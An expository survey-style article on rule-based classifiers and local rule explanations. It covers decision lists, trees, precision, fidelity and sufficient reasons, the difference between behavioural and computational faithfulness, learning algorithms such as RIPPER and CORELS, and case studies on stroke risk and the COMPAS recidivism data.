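# Rule-Based Classifiers and the Faithfulness of Local Rule Explanations

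## Rules, black boxes and two meanings of a faithful explanation

A rule-based classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes by if-then statements, such as "if the applicant has a stable income and low debt, approve the loan". A person can read such a statement and apply it by hand. Many of the most accurate classifiers don't take this form. A neural network, for example, may combine its inputs through millions of learned numbers in a calculation nobody can follow. Researchers have tried to make such models intelligible since at least the early 1990s, and one way is to state rules about a model after it has been trained. Some methods produce a collection of rules that imitates the whole model. Others produce a local rule explanation, which is a rule meant to explain one prediction. Even if that rule always predicts the model's answer, it may not describe how the model arrived at it,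 and much confusion about rule explanations comes from treating these two properties as the same.

### A loan model and the rules that fit it

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed number of classes. The description consists of features, which are recorded properties of the case, such as an applicant's income or age. In machine learning, an algorithm builds this function from past cases whose classes are recorded, as Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*.

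A small example can illustrate most of the ideas needed here. A lender's model takes three yes-or-no features: stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). It approves applicants who have at least two of these and rejects everyone else. There are only eight possible inputs, so we can list them all.

| Stable income (I) | Low debt (D) | Long history (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
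| no | no | no | reject |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". For example, "if I and D, approve" is a rule that holds throughout the table. Rules can be combined into a classifier as a list or a set. A rule list, or decision list, has a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. The list "if I and D, approve; otherwise, if I and H, approve; otherwise, if D and H, approve; otherwise reject" reproduces all eight rows. A rule set, or decision set, has no order, so several rules may apply at once. An applicant with all three features satisfies three approval rules, but these don't conflict because they give the same prediction.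 Guidotti and colleagues note that when rules disagree, the classifier needs another way to settle the conflict.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test. A tree for the loan model might test income first. If income is stable, it tests debt, and if debt is low, it approves the loan. It tests credit history only when one of those two results is favorable and the other is not. Every path from the first test (the root) to a final class (a leaf) is an if-then rule, and each applicant ends at exactly one leaf.

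Another, less common form is the m-of-n rule, which applies when at least m of its n conditions hold. The loan model is a 2-of-3 rule, so one short rule of this form describes it completely. But rule-extraction methods typically join conditions only with "and", and methods with that restriction cannot produce this rule.

### Readable as built, or explained afterwards

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The loan model is easy to understand, but it is still a black box to an applicant who never sees it.

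One remedy is to build a model that people can read from the start. The other is to keep the black box and add an explanation to it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls these "explainable by design" and "post-hoc". A post-hoc explanation often takes the form of a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the outputs of the black box. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, because such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention, a neural-network mechanism that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast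 doubt on that reading. The warning applies less to a short rule list that a computer executes as written, because its steps are visible.

An explanation can be global, covering the whole model and every outcome it can produce, or local, covering a single prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) observes that decision trees can offer both, because a reader can understand a small tree as a whole, and even in a large tree the path from root to leaf explains a single prediction. For the loan model, the three-rule list is a global explanation, while "If I and D, approve" is a local one when given to an applicant who has both. Local explanations are appealing because a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one input.

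### Coverage, precision and fidelity

We can measure how well a rule or a surrogate matches a model with three numbers. All three depend on how often each input occurs, so they require a probability distribution over inputs. Let z be an input drawn from that distribution, let f(z) be the class the model assigns to z, and let A(z) = 1 mean that rule A applies to z.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies:

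coverage(A) = P(A(z) = 1)

Precision is the share, among the inputs to which the rule applies, that the black box classifies as the rule says. With c for the class in the rule's "then" part,

precision(A) = P(f(z) = c | A(z) = 1)

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses essentially these definitions. Its method searches for high-precision rules around the input being explained, and c is the class that the model gave to that input.

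Suppose all eight loan applicants are equally likely. "If I and D, approve" applies to two of them, one with a long history and one without, so its coverage is 1/4. The model approves both, so its precision is 1. Dropping D gives "if I, approve", which applies to four applicants, of whom the model approves three. Coverage doubles to 1/2 and precision falls to 3/4. Adding H to the original rule gives "if I and D and H, approve", which halves the coverage to 1/8 and cannot improve the precision, which is already 1.

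The figure of 3/4 depends on the distribution of applicants as well as on the model. If low debt and long history each occur in nine applicants out of ten, independently of each other and of income, then only one in a hundred applicants with stable income lacks both, and the precision of "if I, approve" is 0.99. If each occurs in two applicants out of ten, the precision is 0.36, even though the model is the same. This matters in practice because many explanation methods query the black box on altered copies of an input, and the designer of the method chooses the distribution of those copies, called the perturbation distribution. The precision of "if I and D, approve" does not depend on that choice, because the rule has no exceptions.

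Fidelity belongs to a surrogate, a model g that assigns a class to every input. It is the share of inputs on which surrogate and black box agree:

fidelity(g) = P(g(z) = f(z))

Fidelity on a test set of n inputs is the number of predictions on which the surrogate and the black box agree, divided by n. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives this formula for classifiers. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true classes, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity also reproduces the black box's mistakes.

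In the loan example, the rule "approve if I and D" has perfect precision, but the full classifier "approve if I and D, otherwise reject" has a fidelity of only 6/8, or 0.75. It wrongly rejects the two applicants who qualify by another pair of features. The three-rule list has a fidelity of 1.

A stricter notion, the sufficient reason, does not use probabilities. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a minimal set of the input's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set S of features gives a sufficient reason for classifier f's prediction on input x if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S, and no proper subset of S has this property. This form of the definition comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that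 sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or PI-explanations.

The applicant with I and D but no H has one sufficient reason for approval, the pair I and D. The applicant with only a stable income has one sufficient reason for rejection, the lack of both low debt and a long history. But the applicant with all three features has three sufficient reasons for approval, one for each pair. Darwiche and Hirth describe the same situation in a college admissions classifier. Passing the exam and having applied before is one sufficient reason to admit a candidate named Greg, and passing the exam and having work experience is another. Some decisions have very many sufficient reasons. Giving only one means selecting it from the others, and the model's outputs give no basis for choosing one pair over another.

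### Same outputs, different computations

The table of eight rows specifies what the loan model returns but not how it computes the answer. One program that fits the table is a counter, which adds 1 for each feature present and approves if the total is at least 2. Another is the decision tree described above. A third stores the eight rows and looks up the answer.

For the applicant with all three features, the explanation "if I and D, approve" is a fair account of what happened if the tree made the decision. The tree tested income, then debt, and returned an approval without reading the credit history. The explanation is wrong if the counter made the decision, because the counter read all three features, gave them equal weight and compared their total, 3, with 2. It never tested whether income and debt were both in order. Yet the rule has exactly the same coverage and precision for both programs.

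An explanation can therefore be faithful in two senses. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement with the model's outputs, and computational faithfulness is agreement with the internal steps that produced them. "If I and D, approve" is behaviourally faithful to both programs but computationally faithful only to the tree. The rule "if at least two of the three hold, approve" would be faithful to the counter in both senses, so the if-then form itself is not the problem.

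The three-rule list matches the counter on all eight possible inputs, yet it describes a procedure that the counter does not follow. Further queries cannot reveal this difference because there are no other inputs to test, so telling the two programs apart requires examining how they work internally.

Different predictions do show that a rule and a model reason differently. If a rule predicts approval for an applicant whom the model rejects, the rule cannot be a correct account of the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research on evaluating explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without endorsing it. The same process does give the same predictions, but the counter and the tree show that different processes can give the same predictions too.

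This also happens beyond toy examples. The admissions classifier in Darwiche and Hirth's paper has two forms, a Bayesian network that calculates with probabilities and a diagram of yes-or-no questions. An algorithm derived the diagram from the network, with a guarantee that both make the same decision on every possible applicant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that of two neural networks with the same input-output behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. With eight inputs, the difference is harmless because it never affects the output. A test of a large network covers only a small fraction of its possible inputs, so two computations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others.

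Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both features correlate with race. A surrogate could therefore predict an arrest on the ground that a defendant is black and match the model's predictions fairly well, yet misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake because it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. The objection is a good one, but it does not apply to ProPublica's report that COMPAS rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. That finding concerns COMPAS's outputs and does not depend on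 any claim about its formula.

### "Fidelity" and "faithfulness" in the literature

Researchers have not settled on terms for this distinction. Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean imitation of the black box's outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, gives it nearly the opposite meaning, defining it as reflecting "the model's true reasoning". The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for accuracy about the reasoning process behind a prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses it for accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input, and notes that other authors call this "fidelity" or "completeness". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats fidelity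 and faithfulness under one heading.

Papers on rules usually use the behavioural sense of faithfulness, often without saying so. Ribeiro and colleagues call their rules "by construction faithful" because the rules have high precision. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes rule explanations on three credit and loan data sets as "completely faithful" because their false positive rate was zero, meaning that no test case that matched an explanation received the other class from the model. LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted formula around one input, had rates between 3 and 20 per cent on the same data. Both results concern only outputs. Dasgupta and colleagues ask that explanations reflect a classifier's "inner workings", but their measures compare only predicted classes. Dembinsky and colleagues' tally for surrogates also suggests a lopsided field, with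 34 publications behind measures of "output faithfulness" and three behind "internal faithfulness". Unless a paper shows otherwise, "faithful rules" probably means that somebody compared outputs.

The closest published match to the distinction above is in Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They separate behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, terms they take from earlier work by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the intermediate values inside the model. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

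From here on, "fidelity" means only the share of inputs on which a surrogate and a black box agree. "Behavioural faithfulness" is broader and means any agreement with the black box's outputs, including the precision of a single rule. "Computational faithfulness" means agreement with the black box's internal steps. Where an author writes "faithful" without saying which kind, we choose the label based on the evidence the author gives.

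## How rule lists predict, how they are learned and why they were called transparent

Long before anyone used rules to explain a neural network, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, could display the rules behind a conclusion when a doctor questioned it. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, note that decision lists have the same form as the rules in those systems. However, an algorithm learns the rules of a modern list from past cases, so no specialist has to write them.

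### A general pattern with exceptions

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs:

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

Each f is one or more conditions joined by "and", and each v is a class, 0 or 1. The last f is always true, so the last pair applies to any input that satisfies no earlier f. The prediction for an input x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ holds for x.

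Rivest suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions at the top. The loan model, which approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H), fits this reading well:

```
if I and D, approve
otherwise, if neither I nor D, reject
otherwise, if H, approve
otherwise, reject
```

Credit history generally determines the result, but it cannot change the result for applicants whose income and debt support the same decision.

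Rivest's paper also contains a learning algorithm. It goes through the possible conditions until it finds one whose matching examples all have the same class. It adds that rule to the list, deletes the matching examples and starts again on the rest. Suppose it works on the eight possible loan applicants and tries single conditions before pairs. Every single condition fails at first, because each matches both approved and rejected applicants. "I and D" succeeds and becomes the first rule. Among the six remaining applicants, all three without a long history are rejected, so "if not H, reject" comes next. The finished list is:

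```
if I and D, approve
otherwise, if not H, reject
otherwise, if I, approve
otherwise, if D, approve
otherwise, reject
```

This list classifies all eight applicants correctly, but it is one rule longer than the list above. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the first choice that works and never reconsiders it. It finds a list that fits the examples whenever one exists, but not necessarily the shortest. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

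Length matters for accuracy as well as for reading. Rivest points out that anyone can fit the data perfectly by turning each example into its own rule, and that such a list may predict new cases badly. A counting argument shows why a limited choice of lists helps. Suppose the algorithm chooses from |F| possible lists. A list that errs on more than a share ε of cases has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples without a mistake. The chance that any bad list fits them all is therefore at most |F|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than δ once

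m ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If there are a million possible lists, 369 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that a list that classifies them all correctly misclassifies at most 5 per cent of new cases, assuming the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

### Learning one rule at a time

Rivest's algorithm fails if two applicants have identical features but different outcomes, as often happens in real records. Clark and Niblett's *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (1989) presents CN2, a method meant to learn simple, comprehensible rules from such noisy data. CN2 is a covering, or separate-and-conquer, algorithm. Quinlan's *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990) describes the steps these algorithms share: find a conjunction of conditions that holds for some examples of the target class and for none of any other class, add it to the rules, remove the examples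 it covers, and repeat while examples of the target class remain.

CN2 relaxes the requirement that a rule cover examples of only one class. It builds each rule by adding one condition at a time and keeps several of the best candidates at each step, so a condition that looks weak alone can still be kept and combined with another. When the search ends, the rule predicts the majority class among the examples it covers. CN2 then removes those examples and looks for the next rule.

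The original version of CN2 scored candidates by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are among the covered examples. A rule that covers a single example gets a perfect entropy score, but that score is a poor guide to how the rule will do on new cases. A later version used Laplace accuracy instead, which for two classes is (correct + 1) / (covered + 2). A rule that is right about its only example scores 0.67, while one that is right about 48 of 50 scores 0.94. The data-mining program Orange offers both measures, according to its documentation page *CN2 Rule Induction*. It also has an unordered mode, which learns rules for each class separately and so produces a rule set.

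*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which guards against noise by testing each rule on examples not used to build it. RIPPER works through the classes from the rarest to the most common.

1. It splits the examples, using two thirds to grow a rule and one third to prune it. These proportions come from *RIPPER*, a set of lecture slides on the algorithm.
2. It adds conditions to the rule one by one until the rule makes no mistakes on the growing examples.
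3. It tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule and keeps the version that does best on the pruning examples.
4. It removes the examples that the rule covers and begins another rule.

In step 2, RIPPER picks the condition with the highest information gain, for which documentation from the software company Pentaho gives the formula

gain = p × (log(p/t) − log(P/T))

The rule covers T examples before the new condition is added and t afterwards, of which P and p, respectively, belong to the target class. If "I" is the first condition in a rule for approval on the loan table, it narrows the rule's coverage from eight applicants, four of them approved, to four applicants, three of them approved. Its gain is 3 × (log₂ 0.75 − log₂ 0.5), or about 1.75. RIPPER stops adding rules for a class when no examples of that class remain, when a new rule is wrong at least half the time, or when the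 rules have become too long for what they achieve. It checks this last condition by adding the length of the rules, in bits, to the length of a list of their mistakes.

Cohen tested RIPPER on 37 benchmark problems against C4.5rules, a leading method that derives rules from a decision tree. RIPPER's error rate was the same or lower on 22 of the 37. It was also much faster on large samples and could handle hundreds of thousands of noisy examples.

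All these methods can miss a pattern that depends on several conditions together. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have exactly one of two features. Each feature alone then matches as many approvals as rejections, so the first greedy choice is arbitrary. *Better Short than Greedy* (Boley, Teshuva and colleagues, 2021) compared greedy search with an exhaustive search for the best next rule on 24 benchmarks. The models in that study add up the weights of all matching rules, so they are not lists, but the search problem is the same. Exhaustive search consistently gave better predictions in models of ten rules or fewer, where a badly chosen rule does more harm than in longer models, and it never took more than two hours.

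### Bayesian Rule Lists and the stroke study

Bayesian Rule Lists, the method of Letham and colleagues, compares whole lists instead of fixing one rule at a time. It first finds every combination of features that is short and common enough to be a candidate condition. In the stroke study, a combination had to occur in at least 10 per cent of patients and contain at most two conditions, which left a little over 2,000 candidates.

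The method then gives every possible list a prior probability, which expresses how plausible the list is before anyone looks at the outcomes. The prior has one setting for the expected number of rules and another for the expected number of conditions in a rule. The researchers chose three and one, so long or elaborate lists start at a disadvantage. The data then adjust these probabilities:

p(list | data) ∝ p(outcomes | features, list) × p(list)

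A long list can still come out ahead, but only if it fits the outcomes much better than a short one.

The 2,000 conditions allow too many lists to score them all, so the method takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes moving, adding or removing a rule, and it accepts or rejects the change so that it visits lists in proportion to their probability. It then selects a highly probable list of typical length from those it visited. Each rule in that list gives a risk instead of a yes or no. If n patients match a rule and no earlier one, and s of them had a stroke, the estimated risk is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

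The study concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Doctors often estimate the risk of stroke with the CHADS2 score. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. Letham and colleagues used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation from an American Medicaid database, covering the year before each patient's diagnosis and the year after. In the year after diagnosis, 1,786 patients (14 per cent) had a stroke. The algorithm could use age, sex and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions.

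The first rule in one of the resulting lists gives a risk of 58.9 per cent for patients over 60 who have hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body that often follows a severe stroke. The next rules cover other signs of an earlier stroke, with a risk of 47.8 per cent, and "mini-strokes", with a risk of 23.8 per cent. Patients who match none of the rules on medical history have a risk of 4.6 per cent if they are 70 or younger and 8.7 per cent if they are older.

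The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had a stroke than for a random patient who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| CHA2DS2-VASc, an extension of CHADS2 | 0.677 |
| CART and C5.0, greedy decision trees | 0.704 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of features | 0.767 |
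| Random forest, an average of many trees | 0.774 |
| Average over all sampled rule lists | 0.775 |

The list beat CHADS2 and is about as easy to use. But the comparison favored the list, because it learned from other patients in the same database, while CHADS2 had been calibrated years earlier on 1,733 Medicare patients. A fairer comparison would test both on a third population. Averaging over all the sampled lists (bottom row) matched the random forest, but Letham and colleagues concede that a person can no longer interpret the result. In this study, the readable single list had an AUC about 0.02 lower than either.

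### CORELS and the certificate of optimality

A random walk may miss the best list, and it gives no warning when it does. CORELS, the algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present, finds the best list and proves that no other list beats it. "Best" means the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λK

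where K is the number of rules, not counting the default at the end, and λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least 1 per cent of the training cases.

On the loan table, rejecting everyone gets four of the eight applicants wrong. The best list with one rule gets two wrong, the best with two rules gets one wrong, and the best with three rules gets none wrong. The third rule corrects the prediction for one applicant in eight, so it improves the score only if λ is below 0.125. With λ at 0.01, the best possible score is 0.03, from a three-rule list with no errors.

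CORELS uses branch and bound to avoid checking every list. It builds lists from the top and calculates, for each unfinished list, a score that no completion of it can beat. For example, a list that starts with "if I, approve" already approves the applicant who has only a stable income, which is one mistake in eight. No later rule can undo this, because the first matching rule decides. Any list that starts this way therefore scores at least 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135. Once CORELS has found a list that scores 0.03, it can discard all of these lists without checking them. It also drops any rule that captures too few cases to offset its penalty. When several unfinished lists contain the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best order.

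Once CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, it has a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no list scores better than the best one it found. Most of the running time goes into the proof. On New York police data about whether officers would find a weapon on a person they stopped, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds on average and needed 70 seconds to finish. With λ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it needed 56 seconds to find the best list and about 1,600 to finish. The certificate holds only for the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions that the researchers supplied, and it does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

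The best-known CORELS lists predict whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the data that ProPublica had collected to examine COMPAS. They split the data into ten parts and learned a list ten times, each time holding out one part for testing. This list is typical of seven of the ten runs:

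```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict a new charge
otherwise, if age is 21–22 and there are 2–3 prior offences, predict a new charge
otherwise, if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict a new charge
otherwise, predict no new charge
```

The ten lists correctly classified 66.5 per cent of the held-out defendants on average. COMPAS, with a medium or high score counted as a prediction of a new charge, correctly classified 66.0 per cent. The difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, did no better by a statistically significant margin. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been correct about 54 per cent of the time, so none of these models is especially good.

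The list could replace COMPAS, but equal accuracy does not make it an explanation of how COMPAS works. CORELS learned the list from what happened to the defendants and never used COMPAS's scores. Two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 32.5 to 99.5 per cent of defendants, depending on how many mistakes they share.

### What a reader can do with a list

A person can apply this rule list in a few seconds without a calculator. For example, suppose a 22-year-old woman has two prior offences. She doesn't match the first rule, but she matches the second, so the list predicts a new charge. If one of those offences was somebody else's, she matches no rule once the record is corrected, so the default applies and the prediction changes. She knows which entries to check and how they affect the prediction. Her lawyer can also object to the rule itself, for instance by asking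 why a court should count her age against her.

COMPAS offers none of this. It uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin observes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also notes that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and suspects that many judges don't know this. The CORELS list omits it too, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

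The list is also a faithful explanation of its own computation, which is the main sense in which rule lists are transparent. But this doesn't settle which condition a prediction should be attributed to when a person matches several rules, and it doesn't show that the conditions cause the outcome. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and should not be used to make policy.

Transparency does not make a model fair either. None of the best CORELS lists used race, even when the researchers allowed it, but they still wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants much more often than for white ones, as COMPAS did. The lists rely on age and criminal record, and black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). Readers can at least trace the disparity to particular rules and argue about whether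 to keep them.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions depends on the claim that readable models are often just as accurate. Rudin limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences. The evidence includes work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed data set. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved accuracy much more. Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and a readable model that Rudin helped to develop won a prize.

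Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect this. With a finite data set, many models usually come close to the highest accuracy while disagreeing about individual cases. Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. Very different algorithms often reach about the same accuracy, as they did on the Broward County data, which suggests that the set is often large.

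Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it is a reasonable one, but a set can contain a huge number of accurate models without containing a short one. The recidivism result is also weaker support than it looks, because recidivism is so hard to predict that a complicated model can improve accuracy only a little. In the stroke study, where there was more to learn, the single list did slightly worse. If many equally accurate models disagree about individuals, a defendant's prediction also depends partly on which model someone happened to choose. Rudin treats this as freedom for experts to pick a model they understand, but the defendant may not see it as a benefit.

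Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, a proposal that doesn't require readable models to be as accurate in every case. A milder version would only make organisations report how well readable models perform on the same task. That seems hard to object to, since it replaces a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement. It would take some effort, because readable models need more computation and expertise to build. Companies that charge for each prediction would also have reason to resist, because a three-line rule list is hard to sell.

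### Images, text and large data sets

A common objection to rules is that they work on tables but fail elsewhere, and Rudin largely accepts this for images, since a short list of conditions on single pixels makes no sense. Moving a bird slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values, but it is still the same bird. Rules have a similar problem with text, because a rule that looks for the word "good" will also match "not good". For images, Rudin proposes a neural network instead of a rule list. The network compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on.

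The number of classes is another obstacle, because a list with K rules and a default can predict at most K + 1 classes. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) shows a four-rule list that sorts animals into seven classes with 87 per cent accuracy. The list gives a probability for each class, but "bug" is never the most likely one. An image classifier with a thousand classes would need at least 999 rules to predict every class, which is too many to be readable.

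Even on tables, exact methods become slow as the data grow. In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) run CORELS on a random sample large enough to guarantee a nearly optimal list. The required sample size depends on the number of features, the permitted length of the list and the desired precision, but not on the size of the full data set. Across eight data sets, the largest with 11 million cases, their method was up to 100 times faster than CORELS on the full data, and its lists were almost as good. On census data about income, the best list had a loss (error rate plus length penalty) of 0.176, and the lists learned from samples had losses between 0.176 and 0.178. A faster variant of Bayesian Rule Lists had a loss of 0.238.

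The guarantee is much looser than these results. At the precision Pellegrina and Vandin used when comparing their method with its faster rivals, it ensures only that the loss is within 50 per cent of the best, a limit of 0.264 on the income data. The Bayesian list would also meet that limit. By their formula, this guarantee requires a sample of about 32,500 cases, almost exactly the size of the original data set. The speed-up on the income data was possible because they had copied every case 100 times to simulate a larger data set. The gains are more convincing on the two data sets that actually contain millions of cases.

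Sampling reduces the number of cases but not the number of possible lists. In the main experiments, each rule had a single condition and no list had more than eight rules. Proença and van Leeuwen count CORELS among the methods that cannot handle more than about a thousand candidate conditions. A table with a few hundred features exceeds that number once rules can combine two features.

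## Why the rule that fires may not be the reason for the prediction

Anyone can see which rule in a rule list fired, meaning which was the first to apply, but that rule may not be the reason for the prediction. Its conditions may not be enough to guarantee the prediction, and some of them may make no difference to it. We can check for both problems by comparing the rule with a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

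### Two lists that differ in one output

Take a list with two yes-or-no features, a and b:

```
if a, predict 0
otherwise, if b, predict 1
otherwise, predict 0
```

An input with b but not a triggers the second rule, "if b, predict 1". But b alone does not guarantee a 1, because the first rule gives a 0 to an input with both features. The absence of a does not guarantee a 1 either, because an input with neither feature gets a 0. The only sufficient reason for the prediction is "not a, and b", but the rule that fired mentions only b.

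Now change the first output to 1:

```
if a, predict 1
otherwise, if b, predict 1
otherwise, predict 0
```

The same input triggers the same second rule, but this time b alone is a sufficient reason, because if a were present, the first rule would fire instead and also predict 1. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) work through this second list as an example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*. A reader who sees only the rule "if b, predict 1" cannot tell which list it came from, or therefore whether b alone is sufficient.

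The stroke list in the previous section could mislead a doctor in this way. A rule near the end gives patients aged 70 or younger a risk of 4.6 per cent. A 65-year-old with hemiplegia also fits that rule's condition, but the first rule gives that patient a risk of 58.9 per cent. The low figure holds only for patients who match none of the earlier rules.

### What earlier rules add to later ones

A rule fires only if its own conditions hold and every earlier rule fails. If Cⱼ stands for the conditions of rule j, then rule k fires exactly when

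not C₁ and not C₂ and … and not Cₖ₋₁ and Cₖ

A late rule therefore implicitly includes the negations of all the rules before it, even though its text doesn't show them. These negations are awkward to write out. A rule with three conditions fails if any one of them is false, so for ten such rules on different features, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to pick one false condition from each. Not every earlier rule matters, though, because one with the same prediction could fire without changing the answer, as in the second list above.

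Which rule fires depends on how someone wrote the list, as the loan model shows. The model approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). Suppose an applicant has I and H but not D. Of the two lists the previous section gave for this model, the one built as a general pattern with exceptions approves her by the rule "if H, approve", and the one from Rivest's greedy algorithm approves her by the rule "if I, approve". The two lists agree on all eight possible applicants, so the same feature values guarantee approval in both. Her only sufficient reason is the pair I and H, and neither rule contains both.

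Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a way to repair such a rule by hand. We start with the conditions of the rule that fired. For each earlier rule with a different prediction, we find the first condition that is false for this input and add the feature value that makes it false. In the first loan list, the only earlier rule that rejects anyone is "if neither I nor D, reject". It does not fire for our applicant because she has I, so we add I to H and get the right answer.

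This method always yields enough conditions to fix the prediction, but it can yield more than necessary. One of their examples begins like this:

```
if x1 and x3, predict 1
otherwise, if x2 and x4 and x6, predict 0
otherwise, if not x1 and x3, predict 1
otherwise, if x4 and x6, predict 0
```

Three more rules follow. If an input has x2, x4 and x6 but not x1 or x3, the second rule fires. Its three conditions do not guarantee the prediction, because adding x1 and x3 would trigger the first rule. If we block the first rule by fixing "not x3", x2 becomes unnecessary, because the fourth rule would still predict 0 if x2 were false. The sufficient reason is then "not x3, x4 and x6". If we block the first rule with "not x1" instead, x2 is necessary, because without it the third rule could fire. A reader looking for a sufficient reason may therefore have to study rules both above and below the one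 that fired.

### Conditions that make no difference

The rule that fires can also include conditions that the prediction doesn't need. Another of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's lists has five rules and a default. For an input with all five features, the third rule fires, which requires all five. But x1 and x2 are enough for the prediction, because whenever any of the other three features is missing, another rule gives the same result. The whole list is equivalent to "if x1 and x2, predict 1; otherwise predict 0".

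Decision trees have this problem too. A path from root to leaf includes every test the tree made, so it always contains enough to determine the prediction, but it may also contain tests that make no difference. The loan tree tests income, then debt, and then credit history if the first two disagree. For the applicant with I and H, the path is "I, not D, H". It would be absurd to tell her that the lender approved her partly because her debt was not low, since I and H are enough for approval. Four of the tree's six paths contain an unnecessary condition like this.

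Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found the same flaw in a small tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the tree follows the path "high humidity, overcast", but it makes the same prediction on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

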